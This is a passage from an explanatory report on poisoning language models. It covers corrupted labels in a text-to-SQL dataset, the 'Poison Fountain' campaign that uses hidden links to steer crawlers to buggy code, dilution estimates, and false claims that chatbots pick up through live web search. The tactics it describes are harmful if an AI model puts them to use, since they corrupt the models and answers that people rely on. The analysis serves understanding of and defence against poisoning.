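Label errors also reduced the accuracy of the largest models in this evidence. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from a public dataset for translating plain English into database queries, and found human errors in 372 of the reference answers. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original answers than on corrected ones. That 62% error rate is far above a typical poisoning budget, but dilution gives little protection to a dataset this small, because an attacker working as an annotator could reach 10% by corrupting only 60 answers.

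### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to degrade language models. It asks website owners to include hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the organizers describe machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The technology news site The Register first reported on the campaign, followed by Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. An anonymous source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies.

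Supporters argue that text scraped from the web is a good point of attack because AI companies depend on it. Even if companies can remove the poison, doing so makes data collection more expensive, and some supporters value any delay in AI development. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a repost of The Register's report, connects the campaign to the October 2025 finding that a few malicious documents are enough to poison a model. That finding, by Souly and colleagues, concerns documents with a trigger, so it does not show that a few pages of faulty code could make a model worse at programming.

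Critics doubt that enough poison will reach a model. algernon (2026), a website operator, objected on a forum that the project tells participants to store its responses, and that serving one stored response to millions of crawlers would poison nothing. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user atomic128, another user replied that predictions of harm assume developers will do nothing about bad data, and pointed out that new models were still getting better at writing code. That improvement does not rule out harm, since the models might have been even better without the poison.

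Dilution is a serious obstacle. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 1% of them would take about 100 billion tokens, or some 60 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Developers can also remove duplicates, block known sources and run code to see whether it works. But faulty code resembles good code far more than random tokens do, so the tiny losses that Ru and colleagues measured with random tokens may understate its effect. Landymore leaves open how many sites will take part and how easily companies can filter the material out. Neither the campaign's supporters nor its critics have presented a measured loss in a deployed model.

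### False answers from live web search

Some apparent poisoning successes do not involve training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes writing a web page falsely claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Developers do not normally train and release a new model within a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search.

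The same applies to an incident in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which people deliberately spreading misinformation got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. "Lobotomising" is the wrong word because a search assistant copies text from web pages into the model's prompt, and the model answers from that text without any change to its weights. The error can disappear as soon as the page drops out of the search results. If poison had damaged the weights, the model would still give worse answers with web search switched off.
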